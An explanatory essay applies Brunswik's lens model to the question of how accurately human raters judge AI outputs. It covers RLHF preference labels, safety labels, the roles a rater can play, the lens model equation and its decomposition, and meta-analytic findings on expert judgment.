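# Which AI Oversight Tasks Human Raters Can Reliably Judge: A Lens-Model Analysis

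## Human ratings as a training signal, and what makes a rating right

In human rating of AI outputs, people judge a model's responses, and developers use those judgments to train the model, filter its outputs or compare it with other models. Developers collect two main kinds of label. A preference label records which of two or more responses a rater thinks is best, or a score for a single response. A safety label records whether, or how far, a prompt or response is harmful or breaks a rule. The newest models still depend on this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the jobs for which the company uses crowd workers.

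Labels help only if raters can judge what they are rating. Psychologists can test this with the lens model, which grew out of research on perception in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a judgment as an inference from visible signs to something the judge cannot see directly. Researchers have used it to study doctors, weather forecasters and investors, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses it to study people reading AI responses.

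### From a vote to a reward model

LMArena (now Arena) is a public website where visitors compare two responses and vote for the better one. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has a commercial interest in criticising free votes, describes a case where the voter chose the wrong response. That response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, while the other correctly explained that their volumes differ. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so at equal depth the round one holds a little over half as much.

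That vote is a preference label. Stored as data, it is one row with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The usual route from such rows to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking yields one comparison for every pair in it, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r$. They fitted it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the rater's choice:

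$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and if $A$ scores 1 point higher, a rater has about a 73% chance of picking it. Fitting raises the score of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, and shifts the scores of similar responses in the same direction. In the last step, which needs no raters, the language model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A cake-pan vote in the training data would lead the reward model to score answers slightly higher if they share whatever set the chosen answer apart from the rejected one.

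Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three rating forms: a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", an eight-point scale without ties, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Lambert also notes that "chosen" means better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all the responses shown can be wrong. In one pair from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and the response the rater marked as more helpful included the remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon".

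Many teams now train models without collecting new human ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, used an existing open reward model and gathered no new human labels. Any mistakes that reward model had learned became part of the training signal.

Developers use safety labels in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues had raters answer yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. A developer can fit a model to answers like these so that it predicts the label for text no rater has seen. This model, called a safety classifier, can screen prompts and responses in a live product. A safety rater would not flag either cake-pan answer, but would flag the same arithmetic error in a medication dose.

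Analysts also use labels directly as test scores. For safety labels, the score is usually the share of responses that raters marked as failures. For preference labels, analysts apply the formula above to whole models instead of single responses (the Bradley–Terry method), which gives each model a strength that predicts how often it wins. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, computed both kinds of score for 13 models, using 26,804 pairwise votes and a larger set of safety and quality ratings from more than 700 clinicians.

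### How a label goes wrong

The criterion is the fact or outcome that a rating is meant to track. For example, if a developer wants the label to track which response is correct, the criterion is correctness. The cues are the features of the response that a rater can observe, such as its length, a citation or a confident tone.

A label can miss the criterion because the truth does not show in the response. The cake-pan answers escape this problem, since anyone can work out the two areas from the dimensions. Another of Surge AI's examples does not: it turns on when Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*, and a voter who has forgotten the film can read both answers closely and learn nothing about which is right. A label can also miss because the rater gives weight to the wrong features. This is Surge AI's own explanation of the cake-pan vote, that the wrong answer looked more confident.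 Or the rater may simply waver, and would have clicked the other button an hour later. (Some raters, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue, hold no preference to begin with.)

We cannot tell from a single vote which of these faults produced it. Surge AI's explanation is plausible, but a careless click would have produced the same data. Telling the faults apart requires many votes from the same rater on responses with varied features, with some items repeated. The distinction matters because each fault has a different remedy. A rater who cannot tell what is true needs a reference source, while one who gives too much weight to confidence needs different instructions or needs to be replaced. Averaging several votes reduces the effect of inconsistent judgment, but not of a bias that all the raters share.

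Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) draw the situation as one diagram in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. The criterion is a point on the left, the judgment is a point on the right, and a column of cues stands between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, like light through a convex lens. Each line on the left shows how closely a cue goes with the criterion, and each line on the right shows how much the judge relies on that cue. Short lines join the cues to one another because cues overlap. A longer answer, for example, often has more headings. An arc over the top connects the criterion to the judgment and represents accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy as a correlation over many items, and the lens model equation divides that correlation into separate parts.

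In the cake pan example, the criterion is whether the answer is right, and the cues include the printed dimensions, the tone and the length. If Surge AI is right about the voter, confident tone had a strong link to the voter's judgment, on the right of the diagram, and a weak link to correctness, on the left, while the dimensions had the reverse.

The relationships on both sides of the lens are uncertain. On the left, the same cue can have different causes, so a confident sentence may come from a correct or a fabricated answer. On the right, people who see identical cues often make different judgments, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

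The Austro-Hungarian psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model for visual perception, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. In 1955, Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied it to expert judgment, using two studies by his own students. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes both. In one, 10 clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot results, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' IQ test scores. The median correlation was 0.47, and even the best weighted combination of the four most valid cues reached only 0.479. When the clinicians also received a record of what the patients had said, the median rose to 0.64. Most of the error therefore came from the limited information in the inkblot results, though some came from clinicians who relied on invalid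 cues or neglected valid ones.

In the other study, clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no outcome data, so the left half of the lens was blank and he could only compare two judges, a medic and a psychologist, with each other.

### What the rater is there to do

The anaesthesia study did not record the outcome, though each patient presumably had one. With AI ratings, it is sometimes unclear whether there is any outcome to record. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) attributes this problem to developers seldom saying what role their raters play. The paper distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. What would make a label right depends on which role the rater has.

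Under extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so the criterion is the judgment the designers would have made. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example. Its makers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened candidate raters partly on agreement with their own rankings. A rater who disagrees with the designers is wrong by definition, even if the rater has better taste. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is a question of this type. Written instructions can make the criterion quite exact. Those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, tell raters that length should usually not directly affect the ranking but may break a tie. If a rater lets length outweigh correctness, anyone can identify the instruction that the rater broke.

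Under evidence, raters report on something that doesn't depend on the designers, often a plain fact. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the right medication dosage. The designers know no better than the raters here, and should defer to people with the relevant expertise. Researchers can test raters on such tasks by setting the right answer in advance. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took pairs of similar long answers, inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer in each pair, and asked three raters which was better. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of their labels, the raters picked the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

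Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks. On Coyne's account, no fact beyond community standards settles whether it is offensive for a model to reproduce offensive words from a popular song, so the criterion is how opinion divides. One rater's reaction is then like one reply to a poll, and cannot be mistaken by itself. The panel as a whole can still be wrong, for example if 70% of its members object to the lyrics but only 40% of the community does. A single rater can also be wrong when the question is whether most people would take offence. Majority voting turns a 60–40 split into "offensive", which discards the split that the developer wanted to estimate.

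Authority is different in kind because the raters decide the question, as a jury or a small legislature would. Their decision gives developers a reason to act whether or not the developers agree. Coyne requires that the raters be a random or representative selection of the public and that the developer consent to be bound. The example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne treats whether a chatbot should take a stance on it as a question of democratic legitimacy, with no fact for the raters' answer to match.

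Few developers have gone that far. In 2025 OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI kept the final decision and warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. Coyne's scheme would place this kind of consultation nearer to evidence about public opinion.

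| Role of the rater | Criterion | Example task | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgment | Excited or neutral tone | Accuracy against items the designers have labelled |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | Accuracy against known answers |
| Evidence about a community | How opinion divides in that community | Is quoting these lyrics offensive? | Fit between the panel's split and a population survey |
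| Authority | None apart from the decision | Answer or decline on a contested election | Steadiness over time, agreement among raters |

### Where accuracy has a meaning

A rating can be accurate only if there is something independent of it to check it against. Surge AI reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In the cake pan example, that disagreement exposes an error, because the answer follows from geometry. If the vote were between two poems about goldfish, disagreement would show only that two readers preferred different poems.

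Where the rating is itself the authority, the left half of the lens will always be empty, because there is no separate criterion to check the rating against. A researcher can still test whether the same people give the same answer a month later and how far they agree with one another, but neither result makes the answer correct. Coyne advises against using agreement to validate such panels at all, since a representative panel whose members disagree may be representing its public well. Consistency over time seems to merit more weight than agreement, because a developer can do little with a decision that reverses when someone asks again.

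The same words on a rating form can belong to any of the roles. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless under company policy, harmless in fact or harmless by the standards of the public. Coyne suspects that this confusion accounts for some of the low agreement in published datasets. If the designers simply want the truth, the facts become the criterion for extension, and developers should choose raters who know the subject over raters who think like the designers. OpenAI also had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a label that was right at one stage could be wrong at the other.

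A criterion can exist but be missing from the data, as in Hammond's anaesthesia study. Developers are then tempted to use more ratings instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it. Success shows that the model has learned to please those raters, but their ratings may still not capture anything that matters.

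In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the answer they preferred no higher for harmlessness than the one they rejected in 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons. The preferred answer scored lower in only 4.0% of comparisons. The other 42% were ties, where the clinician had to choose on some basis other than harmlessness, and the choice was not necessarily a mistake. A preference label is therefore a poor substitute for a safety label, even when the same expert gives both for the same pair. But the harmlessness score is also a clinician's opinion, and Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure what happens to patients. The study compares one judgment with another, so the accuracy of both remains unknown.

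## The lens model equation and how to read it

When the criterion is known, a researcher can work out how much of a rater's error comes from the task and how much from the rater. Suppose a rater scores 200 chatbot answers for factual accuracy, and fact-checkers have already established how accurate each answer is. The researcher records a few cues for every answer, such as its length, the number of sources it cites and how confident it sounds.

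### Two regressions and one correlation

The researcher fits two linear regressions to the same cues, $X_1$ to $X_k$. One predicts the criterion, $Y_e$, and the other predicts the rater's judgment, $Y_s$ (the letters stand for "environment" and "subject"):

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j}X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j}X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ show how each cue is associated with the truth when the other cues are held fixed. The weights $\beta_{s,j}$ are the rating policy. The error terms contain the parts of the truth and the ratings that no weighted sum of the cues can reproduce.

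To get from here to the lens model equation, rescale the criterion and the judgments so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation, which is the rater's achievement $r_a$, now equals their covariance. Write each variable as its prediction (marked with a hat) plus its residual, and the covariance splits into four pieces:

$$r_a = \mathrm{cov}(\hat Y_e,\hat Y_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\hat Y_e,\varepsilon_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_e,\hat Y_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_e,\varepsilon_s)$$

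The residuals from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. Both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues, so the two middle pieces are zero.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let $R_e$ be the correlation between the criterion and its prediction. Because the criterion has a variance of 1, $R_e$ is also the standard deviation of the prediction, and the residual has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. The same goes for $R_s$ on the rater's side. With $G$ for the correlation between the two predictions and $C$ for the correlation between the two residuals, the result is

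$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the first version of this decomposition in 1964, and Tucker proposed the form above in the same year. The decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any rater and any set of cues, even if the cues are useless.

Environmental predictability, $R_e$, is a property of the task. If length, citations and tone are unrelated to accuracy, $R_e$ is close to zero and no weighting of them will help a rater judge it. Matching, $G$, is high when the rater's weights rank the answers in much the same order as the best weights would. Linear consistency, $R_s$, is high when a fixed weighted sum of the cues reproduces the rater's scores.

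The residual correlation, $C$, covers everything else that the rater gets right. Say the rater knows that a battle took place in 1415 and marks down an answer that puts it in 1451. None of the recorded cues reflects the error, so the low score and the low accuracy both end up in the residuals and raise $C$. $C$ also rises when a rater correctly reads cues in combination, for example by trusting a confident tone in a short answer but not in a long one.

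The size of this contribution depends on how much the two regressions leave unexplained. A $C$ of 0.3 adds only 0.06 to achievement if $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 0.9, but 0.16 if $R_e$ is 0.5 and $R_s$ is 0.8. A rater's private knowledge therefore matters most on tasks where the recorded cues predict the criterion poorly.

### A worked example

A rater of factual accuracy with $R_e = 0.5$, $G = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.8$ and $C = 0$ would have an achievement of $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The table below shows how achievement changes when one factor at a time is raised to 1. The last column gives the share of answer pairs in which the rater would pick the more accurate answer.

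| Situation | $R_e$ | $G$ | $R_s$ | $r_a$ | Correct choices in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Perfect consistency | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Perfect matching | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Fully predictive cues | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 66% |

Since the factors multiply, the weakest one offers the largest gain. Here that is the cues: making them fully predictive doubles achievement, while perfect consistency raises it by a quarter. A rater with no faults at all, working from the same poor cues, would reach 0.50. That is hardly better than the flawed rater with perfect cues. (The 0.30 in the second row is also the accuracy to expect from a statistical model of this rater, which is the idea behind bootstrapping.)

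In practice, the factors do not change independently. For example, giving raters a reference source adds a cue and so raises $R_e$, but if a rater ignores the source, $G$ falls and achievement stays the same. The table shows where achievement could improve, but a developer still has to test whether a given remedy improves it.

The last column comes from the formula

$$P(\text{correct choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r_a)}{\pi}$$

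When a rater compares two answers drawn at random, the rater chooses correctly if the difference between their scores has the same sign as the difference between their true accuracies. These two differences correlate at $r_a$, just as the scores and the accuracies do. If the differences are jointly normal, we can picture them as two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is $r_a$. The chance that their signs disagree is that angle divided by $\pi$, so the chance of a correct choice is $1 - \arccos(r_a)/\pi$. The rater is right 50% of the time when $r_a$ is 0, and only 86% of the time when it is 0.9.

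The formula assumes that criterion and judgment follow a joint normal distribution, that the two answers are independent random draws, and that the rater picks whichever answer they would have scored higher, with no ties. Preference data often don't fit the second assumption, because developers usually show two responses to the same prompt. A rater's $r_a$ may be high largely because they notice that answers about tax law are less accurate than answers about spelling, which doesn't help them choose between two answers about tax law. For such pairs, the relevant correlation is between differences in criterion and differences in judgment within a prompt, and it can be much lower. The formula also does not apply when an experimenter fixes the size of the difference, as in the planted-error test described earlier.

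### The terms depend on which cues the analyst records

When an analyst adds or drops a cue, every term in the equation can change except achievement, which depends only on the judgments and the truth.

Suppose two unrelated cues bear on an answer's accuracy, its confident tone and whether its dates are correct. In standardised units, tone has a weight of 0.3 in predicting the truth and 0.6 in predicting the rater's judgment, while the dates have weights of 0.6 and 0.5. Nothing else connects the judgments with the truth. One analyst records both cues, while another records only tone, perhaps because checking dates takes time.

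| | Tone and dates recorded | Only tone recorded |
|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| $R_s$ | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| $G$ | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| $C$ | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| $r_a$ | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The analyst with only one cue would wrongly conclude that accuracy barely shows in the answers, that the rater is erratic and that the rater's weights are perfect. With a single cue, $G$ is always 1 or −1, since both predictions are multiples of the same number. The large $C$ is a sign that something is missing from the cue list. A low $R_e$ on its own means only that the recorded cues predict the truth poorly, not that the truth cannot be seen in the answer.

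Matching needs particular care when cues overlap. Suppose longer answers also tend to have more citations, with a correlation of 0.8. If the truth depends only on citations and the rater looks only at length, $G$ is still 0.8, even though the rater ignores the cue that matters. *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (Castellan, 1973) examines the linear lens model in matrix form, and other researchers credit Castellan with showing that mathematical constraints limit what $G$ can mean. A reward model trained on such a rater's judgments may learn to rely on length, and the model it trains may then produce long answers without the citations that used to go with them.

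### Linear consistency is not retest reliability

$R_s$ measures how well a linear model fits a rater's judgments. Researchers often call it "consistency" or "cognitive control", so it is easy to confuse with retest reliability, which measures whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Unlike $R_s$, retest reliability requires the rater to judge the same items on two occasions.

$R_s$ can be low even when a rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a rater prefers medium-length answers and marks down short and long ones in exactly the same way every time. Retest reliability is perfect, but scores rise and then fall with length, so a linear regression on length finds almost nothing and $R_s$ is close to zero. Consistent use of a cue that the analyst did not record also lowers $R_s$.

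If a rater's lapses are random and independent from one occasion to the next, no model can predict them, so $R_s^2$ cannot exceed retest reliability. An $R_s$ of 0.8 means that the cues account for 64% of the variance in the scores. If retest reliability is also 0.64, the remaining 36% is all noise, and averaging repeated ratings will remove much of it. If retest reliability is 0.95, only 5% is noise. The other 31% reflects something stable about how the rater judges, and averaging will preserve it whether it makes the ratings better or worse.

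A change of policy also lowers $R_s$. A rater who follows one cue for the first 100 answers and an unrelated cue for the next 100 will have an $R_s$ of about 0.71 overall, despite being perfectly predictable within each half. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, criticise the equation because it assigns one fixed set of weights to a person who may be learning or switching between cues, and because a low $R_s$ does not show when the weights changed. They propose a model that follows choices and response times from trial to trial instead. An analyst with ordinary rating data can easily check for a change by fitting the early and late ratings separately and comparing the weights.

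$R_s$ can also come out too high when there are few items, because regression fits even random scores to some degree. With 5 cues and 25 items, random scores produce an average $R_s^2$ of 5/24, which corresponds to an $R_s$ of about 0.46. With 200 items, that $R_s$ drops to about 0.16.

Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, measured model fit and repeatability separately. They asked 97 nurses and student nurses to judge whether patients were at risk of acute deterioration, using 25 written scenarios, including 5 repeats. For the median participant, the counterpart of $R_s$ was 0.999, which means a model of the judgments fitted almost perfectly. Yet on the repeated scenarios, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.78. Judgments this inconsistent cannot be that predictable, so the models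 were probably overfitted, and Yang and colleagues warn that they had too few scenarios for their models. An analyst should therefore estimate $R_s$ on items that were not used to fit the regression, and should include repeated items.

### What judgment studies have found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected five decades of lens model research. They identified about 200 works that might contain the necessary statistics and kept 78 that reported all or nearly all of them, leaving out any study without a criterion. These covered 259 task environments, meaning separate tasks or experimental settings, with an average of 19 judges each making 88 judgments. The total came to almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The working paper gives these values:

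| Term | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, $r_a$ | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Environmental predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Linear consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Residual correlation, $C$ | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

An achievement of 0.55 corresponds to the right choice in about 69% of random pairs, by the conversion above. Putting the five means into the equation gives 0.53 instead of 0.55 because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. Achievement ranged from −0.06 to 1.00, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

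The average for $C$ is low partly because Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experimental papers that reported no value. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. $C$ averaged 0.13 where judges had to find their own cues, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied the cue values. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges who found their own cues used information the investigators had not modelled. People who rate chatbot answers also have to find their own cues, so an analyst should expect a $C$ above zero and measure it.

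Across the environments, achievement correlated at 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with linear consistency and 0.40 with environmental predictability. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that predictability limits accuracy but explains little of the variation in accuracy between environments. That ranking may not carry over to AI ratings. About 80% of the environments came from laboratories, where experimenters can make the cues as informative as they like, and few had cues that barely predicted the criterion. Many of the tasks were also simple. Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three, and a page of text contains many more cues than that.

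Other reviews have found lower accuracy. *A meta-analysis of judgment achievement as defined by the lens model equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found a mean achievement of 0.42 across 43 tasks and 1,032 people, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. The reviews differ at least partly because they included different studies. Many of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments let participants learn over repeated trials, and achievement averaged 0.44 in those that did not.

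*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies with feedback or learning because managers and physicians seldom find out whether they were right. Raters of AI outputs are often in the same position. For 49 tasks, it compared results before and after correcting for flaws in study design, chiefly measurement error. Noise in the judgments or the criterion pulls the correlation between them towards zero by a factor equal to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, and the correction divides by that factor.

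| Term | Corrected for sample size only | Also corrected for measurement error and other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| $G$ | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| $R_e$ | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The fields stayed in much the same order after correction. Corrected achievement was 0.24 in psychology, 0.51 in education, 0.53 in medicine and 0.55 in business, though the business figure fell to 0.22 when the researchers adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished. Where a medical study gave no reliability for its judges, the researchers used an average retest reliability of 0.73 from earlier work, and for judges in education and psychology they assumed 0.90. They describe $R_s$ as the reliability of judgments, but they needed retest figures from elsewhere to correct it, which is further evidence that $R_s$ and retest reliability are different quantities.

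A developer who trains on single ratings should use the uncorrected column, because those ratings include the raters' noise. The corrected column is closer to the accuracy the same raters could achieve if the developer averaged out their lapses. Correcting for errors in the criterion is always appropriate, because a fact-checker's mistake counts against a rater who was right.

### Yes-or-no labels

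A correlation between scores gives equal errors in either direction the same weight and ignores any constant bias. A rater who scores every answer two points too high has the same $r_a$ as one who scores them correctly. Ignoring this bias does no harm when the developer only wants to know which answer is better, but it matters a great deal for safety labels, where the rater must decide whether a response exceeds a threshold.

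Suppose 30% of responses are harmful and a cautious rater flags 10%, all of them correctly. The correlation between the rater's labels and the truth is 0.51. This rater may rank the responses perfectly by harm but set the threshold for flagging too high. An analyst who saw only the correlation might blame the rater's knowledge. Comparing the share of responses flagged with the share that are harmful would show that the rater flags too few.

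Linear regression also suits such labels poorly, since it can predict values below "no" or above "yes". Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes, but it breaks a step in the derivation. Its residuals can correlate with the predictions of the other model, so the two middle pieces no longer vanish. The version that Yang and colleagues used therefore has four terms:

$$r_a = G\,p_e\,p_s + C_1\,q_e\,q_s + C_2\,p_e\,q_s + C_3\,q_e\,p_s$$

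Here $p$, which replaces $R$, is the standard deviation of a model's predicted probabilities divided by that of the actual labels. The quantity $q$ is the same ratio for the residuals. $C_1$ corresponds to the old $C$, while $C_2$ and $C_3$ are correlations between one model's predictions and the other's residuals. For the written scenarios, mean achievement was 0.55. The averages of $G$, $p_e$ and $p_s$ were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.88, and their product, 0.47, accounts for most of the mean achievement.

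*Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (Hamm and Yang, 2017) compares four ways of analysing yes-or-no judgments on the same data. The logistic version explained the largest share of achievement but was the most vulnerable to overlapping cues when there were few items. For up to a quarter of participants, the most important cue depended on the method used. A claim that a rater "mainly goes by tone" should therefore hold under more than one method before anyone acts on it. Two of the methods used confidence ratings to turn each yes or no into a graded judgment, which slightly raised accuracy but required more work from participants.

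Analysts can also use a latent-variable model, which treats each label as showing whether a hidden degree of harm has crossed a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities. If these quantities are normally distributed and correlate at 0.55, and both thresholds sit at the midpoint, the labels correlate at only 0.37. A rater of yes-or-no items can therefore have a much lower correlation than the averages from the meta-analyses while judging just as well. For preference labels, an analyst can run a logistic regression of the choice on the differences between the two responses' cues. Developers use a formula of the same form to fit a reward model.

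### Which items the result covers

Every term in the equation describes a rater working on a particular set of items. Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, so that the cues vary and overlap as they do in ordinary life. He called this representative design. In their introduction to the lens model, Kaufmann and colleagues regret that many studies cite Brunswik without using representative design.

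The range of items alone can change the result. Suppose a rater achieves 0.55 on a broad mixture of good and bad answers. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the same rater would achieve about 0.31 on a set where true accuracy varies only half as much. The score falls because the answers are harder to tell apart, even though the rater is no less skilled. This is likely to happen whenever a developer replaces a model with a better one and the worst answers disappear. Conversely, a test made of glaring errors makes raters look better than they are.

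The way a case is presented can affect how well people judge it. Yang and colleagues drew their scenarios from the records of real emergency patients. Five to seven days after the written test, the same nurses judged the same cases acted out by a computerised manikin with a bedside monitor, breathing sounds and a voice. Achievement fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Repeatability hardly changed, and Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to matching, which fell from 0.72 to 0.69, although that change was of borderline statistical significance. All the nurses did the written version first, but practice should have made the second round easier. The scenarios were also unrepresentative because the researchers chose equal numbers of patients who did and did not deteriorate.

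The averages from the meta-analysis have the same weakness. The cues did not overlap in 62% of the laboratory environments that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, but they overlapped in every field study. Among environments with heavy overlap, achievement averaged 0.36 in the laboratory and 0.61 in the field, though only seven of these environments were from the laboratory. Cues in chatbot answers overlap too. An analyst who writes artificial answers in which length, headings and citations vary independently can estimate each weight more easily, but the resulting $G$ and $r_a$ will apply to answers of a kind that raters seldom see. To learn how accurate raters are on the job, the analyst has to draw items at random from the responses those raters label.

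## Task features that predict good or poor expert judgment

A developer needs many ratings and a known criterion to measure the terms of the lens model equation, and often has neither. The developer can still make a first guess from research on professional expertise, which has found that people judge some kinds of task well and others badly, even after long experience. This research describes those tasks by features that a developer can check before collecting any ratings.

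### Shanteau's theory of expert competence

By the early 1990s, decision researchers had found that experts make flawed judgments, partly because they rely on mental shortcuts, but cognitive scientists had found that experts are competent and think differently from novices in nearly every way. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked mainly at experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

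Shanteau's theory makes competence depend on five things: knowledge of the domain, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills to make tough decisions, suitable decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. The paper concentrates on the task, which earlier research had neglected. It contrasts ten pairs of features:

| Good performance | Poor performance |
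|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
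| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem cannot be broken into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

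Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call this mixed record "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. An auditor may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In the weather studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, forecasts correlated at 0.96 with actual temperatures and at 0.71 to 0.74 with precipitation, but meteorologists who judged the chance of hail from radar scans reached only 0.43.

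Shanteau's features affect several terms of the equation. Static stimuli and predictable problems raise environmental predictability ($R_e$). Repetition and feedback let a judge learn which cues matter, which raises matching ($G$). Decision aids, and problems that can be split into smaller ones, make it easier to follow the same procedure every time, which raises linear consistency ($R_s$).

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

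Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions work. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert but mostly agreed. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

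This definition implies two conditions. First, the environment must offer valid cues, which are signs that someone could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to later events. Second, the judge must have had the chance to learn these cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The judge need not be able to name the cues. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature.

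A valid environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good decisions reliably improve a player's chances, though skilled players still lose hands. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein treat the future prices of individual stocks and long-term political events as having practically no validity, so people don't learn to predict them through experience.

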